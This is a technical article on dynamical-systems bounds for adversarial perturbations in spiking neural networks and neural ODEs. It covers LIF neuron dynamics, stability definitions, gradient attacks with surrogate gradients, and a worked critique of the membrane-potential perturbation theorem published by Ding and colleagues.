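# Dynamical-systems bounds on input perturbations in spiking neural networks and neural ODEs

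## Spiking neurons, neural ODEs and what stability means

In a spiking neural network (SNN), each unit holds an internal value over time and sends out a binary pulse, or spike, when that value crosses a threshold. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a network whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation for a fixed time, after which a final layer converts that state into a class. SNNs attract interest largely because units that rarely spike use little energy on chips built for them. Neural ODEs grew out of deep residual networks, and the memory needed to train one does not grow with depth. Both kinds of network can classify images, but as with other neural networks, a change to the image too small for a person to notice can change the answer.

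The state of either network evolves over time, so control theory, the mathematics of how systems respond to disturbances, offers ways to bound the effect of such a change. Bounds on the internal state, the output spikes and the predicted class are separate claims, because two very close states can lie on opposite sides of a firing threshold, and two different spike trains can give the same class.

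### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of the theory uses the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. The model goes back to Louis Lapicque's experiments on frog nerves in 1907, and Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, derive it from a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Input current charges the capacitor while the charge leaks away through the resistor. In discrete time, a neuron with membrane potential $u$ takes three actions per step. It keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its old potential and adds its weighted input, it fires if the result reaches the threshold $v_{th}$, and it resets if it fired:

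$$v[t] = \lambda\, u[t-1] + \sum_j w_j s_j[t], \qquad s[t] = H(v[t] - v_{th})$$

Here $v$ is the potential before the reset and $u$ the potential after it, the $s_j$ are the incoming spikes, the $w_j$ are learned weights, and $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The leak factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Two resets are common:

$$\text{to zero: } u[t] = v[t]\,(1 - s[t]) \qquad\qquad \text{by subtraction: } u[t] = v[t] - v_{th}\, s[t]$$

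The reset to zero discards any potential above the threshold, while the reset by subtraction carries the excess forward. The table gives $v[t]$ under each reset for a neuron with $\lambda = 0.8$, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.80 per step. The last column gives $v[t]$ for the same neuron with a slightly larger input.

| Step | Reset to zero, input 0.80 | Reset by subtraction, input 0.80 | Reset by subtraction, input 0.85 |
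|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 1.440, spike | 1.440, spike | 1.530, spike |
| 3 | 0.800 | 1.152, spike | 1.274, spike |
| 4 | 1.440, spike | 0.922 | 1.069, spike |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.537, spike | 0.905 |

At step 2 the neuron fires under both rules. Resetting to zero returns it to its starting value, so it fires every second step. Subtraction leaves it with 0.440, which the leak reduces to 0.352, and the next input pushes it over the threshold again at step 3.

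The last two columns show the effect of a change in input. Up to step 4, the gap between the potentials grows smoothly from 0.05 to about 0.15. At step 4 the disturbed neuron fires and the undisturbed one does not, and after the reset the gap is 0.85. The larger input has moved one spike from step 5 to step 4. Both neurons fire three times in five steps, so a classifier that only counts spikes would give the same output for both. With the reset to zero, the larger input would not have moved any spikes.

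Papers differ in small conventions that change the constants in a bound. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2024) resets to zero and uses the equations above. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) subtracts the threshold instead, one step later, so the leak never acts on the subtracted amount. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the input by $1-\lambda$, a factor that other papers absorb into the weights. Some work drops the leak by setting $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments of *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025). An old disturbance then never fades, so arguments that rely on the leak to shrink it no longer apply.

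A network stacks such neurons in layers, and each layer's spikes are the next layer's input. In direct coding, the usual choice in this literature, the image is not converted to spikes first. Its pixel values enter the first layer as a constant current at every time step, typically for four to eight steps. Rate coding instead turns brighter pixels into more frequent spikes, and latency coding turns them into earlier ones. At the output, Araya and colleagues pick the class whose neuron fired most often, while Schmolli and colleagues let the output neurons accumulate potential without leaking and compare the totals. The second readout gives real-valued scores even though the earlier layers output only zeros and ones.

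### Neural ODEs

A residual network, the standard deep architecture for images, updates its hidden state by adding a learned correction at each layer: $h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t)$. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, asked what happens with more and more layers that each take a smaller step. In the limit the sequence of layers becomes a differential equation, and the whole classifier has three parts:

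$$h(0) = \phi(x), \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = f(h(t), t), \qquad \hat{y} = W h(T) + b$$

An encoder $\phi$ turns the image $x$ into a starting state. The learned function $f$, called the vector field, gives the direction and speed of motion at every state, and the state moves accordingly until time $T$. A linear layer then converts the final state into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. For images, $f$ is commonly a small convolutional network, as *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Some authors instead take $f$ from the equations of a physical system, such as coupled oscillators. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Chen and colleagues' neural ODE had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network, and used about a third of the parameters.

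A numerical solver approximates $h(T)$ to a tolerance the user sets. A theorem about the differential equation covers the exact solution, so to apply it to the program that runs, one has to add the solver's error.

Which stability results are relevant depends on how the model takes in the image. In a directly coded SNN, the image enters at every time step, so a disturbed image affects the neurons throughout the run. In a neural ODE of the form above, the image only sets $h(0)$, so disturbing it changes only the starting point. One exception is *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022), whose vector field $f(h, x, t)$ takes the image as an argument throughout, so an attack changes both the starting point and the dynamics.

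### Perturbations and attacks

An attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that, when added to the image $x$, makes the network's loss on the true label $y$ as large as possible, subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$; with $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes. A common setting for small colour photographs is $p = \infty$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

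The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step and moves the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. The result depends on the step size and the number of steps. Auto-PGD adapts the step size as it runs, so the user doesn't have to choose it. It is the core of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two different losses, then FAB, which looks for a nearby decision boundary, then Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.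 An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The ensemble remains a standard benchmark for conventional networks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

### Surrogate gradients

Gradient attacks run into an obstacle with SNNs. The step function that produces a spike is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where it has none. By the chain rule that zero multiplies everything upstream, and no gradient reaches the pixels. Training meets the same problem. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, survey the usual remedy, which is to leave the spikes as they are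 when the network runs forward and to put a smooth stand-in for the derivative into the backward calculation. One popular stand-in comes from the arctangent:

$$H'(x) \approx \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}, \qquad x = v[t] - v_{th}$$

$\alpha$ sets how sharp the bump around the threshold is. With $\alpha = 2$, the surrogate slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.29 half a unit away. With $\alpha = 10$, it is 5 at the threshold and 0.08 half a unit away. A sharp bump resembles the true step more closely but gives almost no signal for neurons far from firing. Widening the bump gives a signal everywhere, but that signal may point the wrong way.

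*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) points out that a surrogate gradient is not, in general, the true gradient of any smoothed version of the loss. An attacker who follows one is therefore not guaranteed to increase the loss. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compares seven surrogates inside Auto-PGD and finds that the choice strongly affects how often the attack succeeds, although earlier work had found that it matters little for training.

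Schmolli and colleagues show how much the choice of surrogate changes an attack's effect on the same SNN. The network classifies 89.5% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under FGSM with $\epsilon = 8/255$, its accuracy falls to 54.81% if the attack reuses the surrogate from training, and to 50.40% with the best single surrogate they tried. With the crudest option, which treats the spike function as the identity in the backward pass, accuracy stays at 88.83%, and a careless evaluator might conclude that the network is nearly immune. When they try 19 backward rules in turn and count an image as lost if any of them succeeds, accuracy falls to 41.1%.

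Even that may overestimate robustness. Wang and colleagues adapt the sharpness $\alpha$ separately for each neuron, time step and image during the attack, by tracking how far that neuron's potential typically lies from its threshold. They also found that PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged on robustly trained SNNs after hundreds of iterations, and they designed a replacement with steadier steps. Their attacks succeeded more often across several training methods, architectures and neuron models, and they conclude that the field has significantly overestimated the robustness of current SNNs. Robustness figures for SNNs obtained with a single fixed surrogate, as in much of the earlier literature, should be discounted accordingly.

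### Empirical and certified accuracy

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks somebody tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof rules out every perturbation within the stated size, tried or not. The true robust accuracy, which nobody can usually compute, lies between them:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

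A stronger attack can only lower the right-hand figure, and a sharper proof can only raise the left-hand one. The gap is often wide, and a high empirical figure alone doesn't show whether the network is robust or the attack was weak. One simple check is to run the attack for longer. When Schmolli and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 40, the accuracy of their densely connected SNN fell only from 27.9% to 25.8%, which suggests that this attack had roughly converged.

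A theorem that bounds a network's state counts as a certified result only once someone has computed the bound numerically and compared it with the gap between the class scores.

### Stability, in seven definitions

Two toy equations illustrate the definitions. Under $dh/dt = -h$, every state decays towards zero, and a starting error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.037 by time 1. Under $dh/dt = h$, the same error grows to 0.27 by time 1.

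The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(a) - g(b)\| \le L\,\|a - b\| \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

The outputs are never more than $L$ times as far apart as the inputs. When this condition holds for the whole map from image to scores, it directly bounds the effect of an attack. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues assume it for the vector field because it guarantees that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point. For a vector field, however, the condition does not distinguish growth from decay, since both toy equations have $L = 1$. The step function of a spiking neuron has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change across the threshold changes the output by 1.

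The next three definitions concern an equilibrium $h^*$, a state at which the vector field is zero and motion stops. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if

$$\text{for every } R > 0 \text{ some } r > 0 \text{ gives: } \|h(0) - h^*\| < r \;\Rightarrow\; \|h(t) - h^*\| < R \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

A state that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays as close as one likes, though it need not get any closer. Asymptotic stability adds that, for every start near enough,

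$$\|h(t) - h^*\| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

so the state eventually returns to the equilibrium. Since a neural ODE stops at a fixed time $T$, "eventually" may come too late. Exponential stability supplies the missing rate, with constants $C \geq 1$ and $\kappa > 0$:

$$\|h(t) - h^*\| \le C e^{-\kappa t}\, \|h(0) - h^*\|.$$

The distance to the equilibrium falls at least as fast as a decaying exponential, up to the factor $C$. If $C$ is large, the distance can grow for a while before it shrinks.

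Proving any of this from the definitions would mean solving the differential equation, which is rarely possible. A Lyapunov function avoids that. It is a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \nabla V(h) \cdot f(h) < 0 \quad \text{for } h \ne h^*.$$

$V$ acts like a height, and the state always moves downhill. The condition involves only the vector field at each state, so one can check it without computing a trajectory. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use the stronger requirement $dV/dt \le -\kappa V$, which integrates to $V(h(t)) \le V(h(0))\,e^{-\kappa t}$. They also require $V$ to lie between two fixed multiples of the distance to the equilibrium, $\underline{\sigma}\|h - h^*\|$ and $\overline{\sigma}\|h - h^*\|$. Together these two requirements give exponential stability with $C = \overline{\sigma}/\underline{\sigma}$.

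Contraction compares two trajectories $h_a$ and $h_b$ with each other and needs no equilibrium:

$$\|h_a(t) - h_b(t)\| \le C e^{-ct}\, \|h_a(0) - h_b(0)\|, \qquad c > 0.$$

In a contracting system, any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. This is often more useful against attacks than exponential stability alone. Let $h_a$ start from the clean image and $h_b$ from the attacked one. Contraction bounds their final separation by a multiple of the initial perturbation. Exponential stability alone bounds it by a multiple of how far both started from the equilibrium, which may be large even when the attack is tiny. The drawback of contraction in a classifier is that it also draws together images from different classes.

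The L2 gain is about signals, meaning inputs and outputs that extend over time. Ding and colleagues take the definition from Hassan Khalil's textbook on nonlinear systems. The size of a signal $d$ is $\|d\|_{L_2} = \sqrt{\int \|d(t)\|^2 dt}$, with a sum in place of the integral for discrete steps, and the gain is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $\beta \geq 0$ gives

$$\|y\|_{L_2} \le \gamma\, \|d\|_{L_2} + \beta$$

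over every stretch of time from the start. The total energy of the response is at most a fixed multiple of the total energy of the disturbance, apart from a constant offset. The energy of the disturbance depends on how long it lasts: a fixed change to a static image, presented for four steps, has an L2 norm twice that of the same change presented once.

Lyapunov, asymptotic and exponential stability, and contraction as written above, describe how a system behaves when only its starting state is disturbed. They therefore suit a neural ODE that receives the image only through $h(0)$. The L2 gain covers a disturbance that acts throughout, as when an SNN receives the altered image at every step. A Lipschitz constant can cover either case, depending on whether the function takes a starting state or a whole input sequence. When the vector field takes the image as an argument, as in *LyaNet*, a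 guarantee about disturbed starting states covers only part of the attack.

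## Bounding the change in a spiking neuron's membrane potential

### The leak factor and robustness

An experiment on the leak factor $\lambda$ prompted much of the interest in the stability of spiking neurons. In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional SNN on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\lambda$, using random spike trains to encode the images. They attacked each version with FGSM and PGD at $\epsilon = 8/255$. As $\lambda$ fell to 0.95, accuracy under attack rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, while accuracy on clean images varied by about 2 points.

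Their explanation is that a leakier neuron fires less often. If a neuron receives the same input $I$ at every step, its potential reaches the threshold after $n$ steps, where

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{\log \lambda}{\log\left(1 - (1-\lambda)\,v_{th}/I\right)}.$$

The effect is largest for weak inputs. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.06, the neuron fires every 19 steps at $\lambda = 0.99$ and every 35 steps at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an input below 0.05 never makes it fire. Sharmin and colleagues take sparser firing to mean greater robustness, but the formula doesn't describe how a perturbation spreads.

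The experiment is also a mild test because the attacker computed the perturbations on a separate, conventional network and transferred them to the SNN. When the attacker could use the SNN's own surrogate gradients, an SNN of the same design with $\lambda = 0.99$ classified only 3.8% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 1.8% for its conventional counterpart.

In *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) varied the firing threshold and the number of time steps, and credited the leak study to Sharmin and colleagues. Ding and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence for the leak factor, but wrongly describe it as a search over leak values. In El-Allami and colleagues' MNIST experiments, PGD reduced the accuracy of an SNN with a threshold of 0.25 and 56 time steps from 95%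 to 8%, while one with a threshold of 0.75 and 72 time steps started at 97% and lost only 6 points. The threshold determines when a neuron resets, so these results are evidence about the reset at least as much as about the leak.

Later evidence on the leak is thin. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) plots the size of the internal perturbation against the leak factor in a directly coded network, but averages over only two images. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FEEL-SNN*, combined a frequency-based input encoding with what they call an evolutionary leak factor, and reported better robustness. Lai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Total Variation Framework for Membrane Potential Perturbation Dynamic*, retested that method together with adversarial training. It kept 41.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, but only 1.63% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.39% for an adversarially trained SNN without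 the method. Because the method also changes the encoding, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, but it does show that a gain under a weak attack can be a poor guide to robustness under a stronger one.

### The perturbation recursion

The leak acts on everything a neuron has stored, including whatever an attack has added. Ding and colleagues put this into an equation by considering the same neuron in two runs, one on the clean input and one on the perturbed input, and subtracting. Let a tilde mark the perturbed run, and let $\Delta$ stand for perturbed minus clean. (Their paper subtracts the other way round, which only flips the signs.) As long as neither run has fired, no reset has occurred, and the two LIF equations differ by

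$$\Delta v[t] = \lambda\, \Delta v[t-1] + d[t], \qquad d[t] = \sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_j[t].$$

Here $d[t]$ is the change in the neuron's weighted input at step $t$. At each step the neuron keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the old difference and adds the new one. In the first layer of a directly coded network, the image is the same at every step, so $d$ is constant and the recursion sums to

$$\Delta v[t] = \frac{1-\lambda^t}{1-\lambda}\, d.$$

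With $\lambda = 0.99$, the factor in front of $d$ is 7.73 after eight steps. A 3×3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights. If each has size 0.1, an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ can change the neuron's input by up to $27 \times 0.1 \times 8/255 = 0.085$ per step. After eight steps without a spike, the potential can be off by 0.65, or about two thirds of a threshold of 1.

Without a leak, the factor is $t$, so the difference grows linearly for as long as the network runs. *Fractional-order Spiking Neural Network* (2025) derives the same linear growth in continuous time. It then replaces the ordinary derivative in the neuron's equation with a fractional one of order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The fractional derivative's memory of past inputs slows the growth to $t^\alpha$. That calculation also leaves out the reset.

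Under constant input, the clean potential before the first spike is the clean input times the same factor that multiplies the perturbation. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the signal and the perturbation in equal proportion. If leak protects the neuron, the benefit has to come from the threshold or from inputs that vary over time.

Once a neuron fires, the reset enters. The reset to zero makes the stored potential $u[t-1] = v[t-1](1 - s[t-1])$, and subtracting the two runs now gives

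$$\Delta v[t] = \lambda\, \Delta v[t-1] + d[t] - \lambda\big(\tilde v[t-1]\,\tilde s[t-1] - v[t-1]\,s[t-1]\big).$$

The last term depends on which of the two runs fired at the previous step. Working through the four possibilities shows what it does:

| Fired at step $t-1$ | Difference at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Neither run | $\lambda\,\Delta v[t-1] + d[t]$ |
| Both runs | $d[t]$ |
| Perturbed run only | $-\lambda\, v[t-1] + d[t]$ |
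| Clean run only | $\lambda\, \tilde v[t-1] + d[t]$ |

When both runs fire, both potentials reset to zero, which erases the accumulated difference. When only one fires, the difference jumps to roughly $\lambda$ times the potential of the run that did not fire. That potential can lie just under the threshold, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can produce a jump of almost $\lambda v_{th}$.

With reset by subtraction, the last term is $-\lambda v_{th}(\tilde s[t-1] - s[t-1])$ instead. This term is zero when both runs fire, so the reset does not reduce the difference between their membrane potentials. When only one run fires, the reset shifts the difference by exactly $\lambda v_{th}$.

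### Leaving out the reset

Ding and colleagues drop the reset term at every step and name what remains the membrane potential perturbation dynamics (MPPD). To keep it apart from the true difference $\Delta v$, call its value $m$:

$$m[t] = \lambda\, m[t-1] + d[t], \qquad m[0] = 0.$$

MPPD is meant to be a smooth measure of how strongly an input perturbation disturbs a neuron. Existing measures compared spikes, either through average firing rates or step by step, so they changed in jumps. In a 30-step simulation with a constant perturbation, the rate-based measure fluctuated heavily while MPPD rose smoothly. With random noise added to the input, MPPD followed a smoothed version of the noise. This is expected because MPPD is a linear filter applied to the change in input. The simulation does not show that MPPD follows the neuron's actual potential.

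We can check that with their example, in which a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives a constant input of 0.3 in the clean run and 0.4 in the perturbed run. The table uses the reset to zero and $\lambda = 0.99$, the value in their experiments.

| Step | Clean $v$ | Perturbed $\tilde v$ | True difference $\Delta v$ | MPPD $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.796 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
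| 3 | 0.891 | 1.188, spike | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 1.182, spike | 0.400 | −0.782 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.796 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 6 | 0.597 | 1.188, spike | 0.591 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 0.891 | 0.400 | −0.491 | 0.679 |
| 8 | 1.182, spike | 0.796 | −0.386 | 0.773 |

At step 4 the true difference is twice as large as MPPD and has the opposite sign, so a bound on MPPD does not bound the change in the potential. Over a longer run, MPPD is too large. It reaches 2.60 by step 30, although the true difference in this example never exceeds 0.89, because the resets keep both potentials low.

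The table also shows a small mistake in the paper. Ding and colleagues state that the equation without a reset holds up to and including the clean neuron's first spike, at step 4, but it fails there because the perturbed neuron fired at step 3. The equation holds only up to the first spike in either run.

MPPD drops the reset only in the layer being analyzed. The $\Delta s_j$ are the actual spike differences of the layer below, produced with resets in place. Without the layer's own reset, MPPD alone does not determine how that layer's output spikes change, which one would need to know to extend a bound to the next layer.

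There is a case in which leaving out the reset is safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingNav*, study a spiking network that steers an agent through indoor scenes and uses the reset to zero. They keep the reset in their analysis and restrict the perturbation instead, so that it never changes which steps a neuron fires at. For a single neuron the argument is short. If both runs always fire together, only the first two rows of the table of cases can occur, and the reset can only erase differences. By induction, $|\Delta v[t]|$ is at most $B[t]$, where

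$$B[t] = \lambda B[t-1] + |d[t]|, \qquad B[0] = 0.$$

If $B[t]$ is smaller than the distance between the clean potential and the threshold at every step, the two runs must fire at the same steps, and the bound holds. The bound needs the absolute values because $|m[t]|$ can be smaller than the true difference even when all the spikes agree. This can happen when a positive change in input cancels, in $m[t]$, an earlier negative change that the real neuron has already erased.

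In the network of Zhang and colleagues, the stored potentials also feed back into one another through a learned matrix $W_h$. The matrix $\lambda I + W_h$ therefore replaces $\lambda$, and a leak factor below 1 no longer guarantees that old differences fade.

### The L2-gain theorem and its proof

For a whole layer, let $m[t]$ be the vector of MPPD values, $W$ the weight matrix, and $\Delta s[t]$ the vector of spike differences arriving from the layer below. The recursion is $m[t] = \lambda m[t-1] + W\Delta s[t]$. Theorem 3.1 of Ding and colleagues states that over $T$ steps

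$$\|m\|_{L_2} \le \gamma\, \|\Delta s\|_{L_2}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}\;\|W\|.$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. For spike inputs, each changed spike adds 1 to the sum of squares under the root in the norm on the right. The constant $\beta$ in the definition of the gain is zero because MPPD starts from zero.

The proof in their appendix begins by writing out the recursion. The perturbation at step $t$ is the sum of everything that has arrived so far, discounted by its age:

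$$m[t] = W\Delta s[t] + \lambda W \Delta s[t-1] + \dots + \lambda^{t-1} W \Delta s[1].$$

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and $\|W\Delta s\| \le \|W\|\,\|\Delta s\|$. With $a[t]$ short for $\|\Delta s[t]\|$, this gives

$$\|m[t]\| \le \|W\| \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \lambda^k\, a[t-k].$$

The argument is sound up to this point. The proof next squares both sides and sums over time. The squared right-hand side contains the square of a weighted sum, $\left(\sum_k \lambda^k a[t-k]\right)^2$, which the appendix replaces with the weighted sum of squares, $\sum_k \lambda^k a[t-k]^2$. In the resulting sum over $t$, $a[T]^2$ appears once and $a[1]^2$ has weight $1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}$. None of the weights exceeds $1/(1-\lambda)$, and taking the square root gives the stated $\gamma$.

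The replacement is not valid. It would be if the weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ added up to at most 1, but the first weight alone is 1, so they add up to more. For example, with two steps and $a[1] = a[2] = 1$, the square of the weighted sum at step 2 is $(1+\lambda)^2$, which is larger than the weighted sum of squares, $1 + \lambda$.

A theorem can still be true if a step in its proof is wrong, so we test the conclusion separately on one neuron with $W = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Suppose its input neuron fires at each of three steps in the perturbed run and at none in the clean run, so the spike difference is 1 at each step.

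- The recursion gives $m = 1$, then $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, then $0.75 + 1 = 1.75$.
- The L2 norm of the response is $\sqrt{1 + 2.25 + 3.0625} = 2.51$.
- The L2 norm of the spike difference is $\sqrt{3} = 1.73$.
- The ratio is 1.45, and the theorem allows at most $\sqrt{1/(1-0.5)} = 1.41$.

The theorem is therefore false as stated. If the difference continues for ten steps, the ratio rises to 1.83, and it approaches 2 as the run gets longer.

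The repair takes one line. Split each term $\lambda^k a$ into $\lambda^{k/2} \cdot \lambda^{k/2} a$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big(\sum_k \lambda^k a[t-k]\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_k \lambda^k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \lambda^k a[t-k]^2\Big).$$

The second factor on the right is the expression that the appendix uses. The first factor is the one it leaves out, and it is at most $S_T = 1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}$. When the inequality is summed over $t$, the second factor contributes another $S_T$, just as in the published argument. The square root of $S_T^2$ is $S_T$, so

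$$\|m\|_{L_2} \le S_T\,\|W\|\,\|\Delta s\|_{L_2} = \frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}\,\|W\|\,\|\Delta s\|_{L_2} \le \frac{\|W\|}{1-\lambda}\,\|\Delta s\|_{L_2}.$$

This is a special case of Young's inequality for convolutions, which bounds the L2 norm of a filtered signal by the sum of the filter's absolute weights times the L2 norm of the original signal. No smaller constant than $\|W\|/(1-\lambda)$ works for runs of every length, because a constant disturbance can come arbitrarily close to it. The true gain is larger than the $\gamma$ given by Ding and colleagues, although their remark that $\gamma$ is not a tight bound would suggest that it is smaller.

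The table compares the published constant with the correct ones, all for $\|W\| = 1$. The third column gives the ratio that a constant difference actually produces in eight steps.

| $\lambda$ | Published constant | Ratio for a constant difference, 8 steps | Correct bound, 8 steps | Correct bound, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 3.91 | 5.70 | 10 |
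| 0.99 | 10 | 4.92 | 7.73 | 100 |

In the paper's experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the network runs for eight steps. The leak has little effect over so few steps, and the correct bound of about $7.7\|W\|$ is below the published $10\|W\|$. The published inequality therefore holds in that setting, though the proof does not establish it. With the same leak factor and a constant difference, the ratio exceeds 10 at step 18 and reaches 41 over 100 steps, the number that Sharmin and colleagues used for their small CIFAR-10 network.

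The error most affects how the bound depends on the leak. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the published constant by a factor of 2.2 and the correct constant for runs of any length by a factor of 5. Over eight steps, however, the correct bound only falls from 7.73 to 6.73. The advice that Ding and colleagues draw from the theorem, to keep the weights small and let training adjust the leak at each step, still helps reduce the bound, but over eight steps changing the leak reduces it much less than either constant suggests.

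No correction to the paper by Ding and colleagues has been published. The conference proceedings list no erratum, and the preprint record shows only the version submitted on 31 May 2024. Anyone can repeat the three-step check by hand.

### MPPD as total variation

Lai and colleagues prove a related bound with the right dependence on the leak, and do not comment on the earlier constant. Their Theorem 4 adds up absolute values instead of squares. In discrete time it reads

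$$\sum_{t}\sum_i |m_i[t]| \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|_1}{1-\lambda}\; \sum_{t}\sum_j |\Delta s_j[t]|,$$

where $\|W\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, that is, the largest total effect that one incoming neuron has on the layer. The sum on the right simply counts the changed input spikes. Each of them adds at most $\|W\|_1$ to the layer's total perturbation when it arrives, $\lambda\|W\|_1$ one step later, and so on, for a total of at most $\|W\|_1/(1-\lambda)$. This is the same bookkeeping that Ding and colleagues applied to squares, and for absolute values it is valid. In the three-step example the sums are 4.25 and 3, a ratio of 1.42, and the theorem allows 2.

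Their bounds for continuous time contain the factor $1/|\ln\lambda|$ in place of $1/(1-\lambda)$. The discrete factor is the larger one, although the appendix claims it is smaller. At $\lambda = 0.5$, $1/(1-\lambda)$ is 2 and $1/|\ln\lambda|$ is 1.443. The theorem is unaffected because it states the discrete factor separately for the sum of absolute values. It gives no discrete factor for the version with squares, and using the continuous one for an ordinary SNN would be a mistake, since the ratio in the three-step example is 1.451, which exceeds 1.443. The proof of the squared version also omits the cross terms from the square of a sum over past times. The final bound for continuous time is still correct, because it follows directly from Young's inequality.

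Lai and colleagues' larger aim is to justify dropping the reset. They say in their abstract that discarding it "may be insufficient in perturbation characterization", and they propose to read MPPD as total variation. Total variation measures how much a function changes across its domain. For a sequence of numbers, it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. Researchers have used it in image processing since the early 1990s to remove noise without blurring edges, because a noisy picture has a higher total variation than one made of a few flat regions.

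To apply the idea to a neuron, they define the "local variation" of the potential at neuron $i$ and time $t$ as the difference between the clean and perturbed potentials. They call the sum of its absolute values the TV-ℓ1 form and the sum of its squares the TV-ℓ2 form, which matches the penalty that Ding and colleagues use in training. They require only that the perturbation be a measurable function of $i$ and $t$.

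The quantity Lai and colleagues use compares the clean and perturbed runs at the same point, whereas ordinary total variation compares neighbouring points of one function. If the clean potential were 0.5 at every step and the perturbed one 0.6, their quantity would grow by 0.1 per step, but each sequence would have an ordinary total variation over time of zero. Without a perturbation, their quantity would be zero however much the potential moved.

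The name would do no harm if the theorem delivered the justification. Theorem 1 asserts that the local variation, defined as a difference of actual potentials, obeys the recursion without the reset:

$$\Delta v_i[t] = \lambda\,\Delta v_i[t-1] + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\Delta s_j[t] \quad \text{for all } i, t.$$

This contradicts the paper's own first equation, which gives the same difference with the reset term included. In the example with inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, the left side is −0.782 at step 4 and the right side is 0.394. The measurability condition doesn't exclude this example, because the paper allows all subsets to count as measurable in the discrete case, which makes every function on a finite set of neurons and time steps measurable. The proof shows that each side of the equation is well defined, but not that the two sides are equal. The total-variation reading therefore gives no reason to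 leave out the reset.

The paper gives two further arguments for using absolute values rather than squares. One relies on the coarea formula, a classical result that the total variation of an image equals the combined length of its contour lines over all brightness levels. In the version for spiking networks, the left side is the summed difference between the clean and perturbed potentials, but the right side measures only the level sets of the clean potential. The right side is therefore the same for every attack, while the left side is zero without an attack and usually positive under a strong one, so the formula cannot hold in general.

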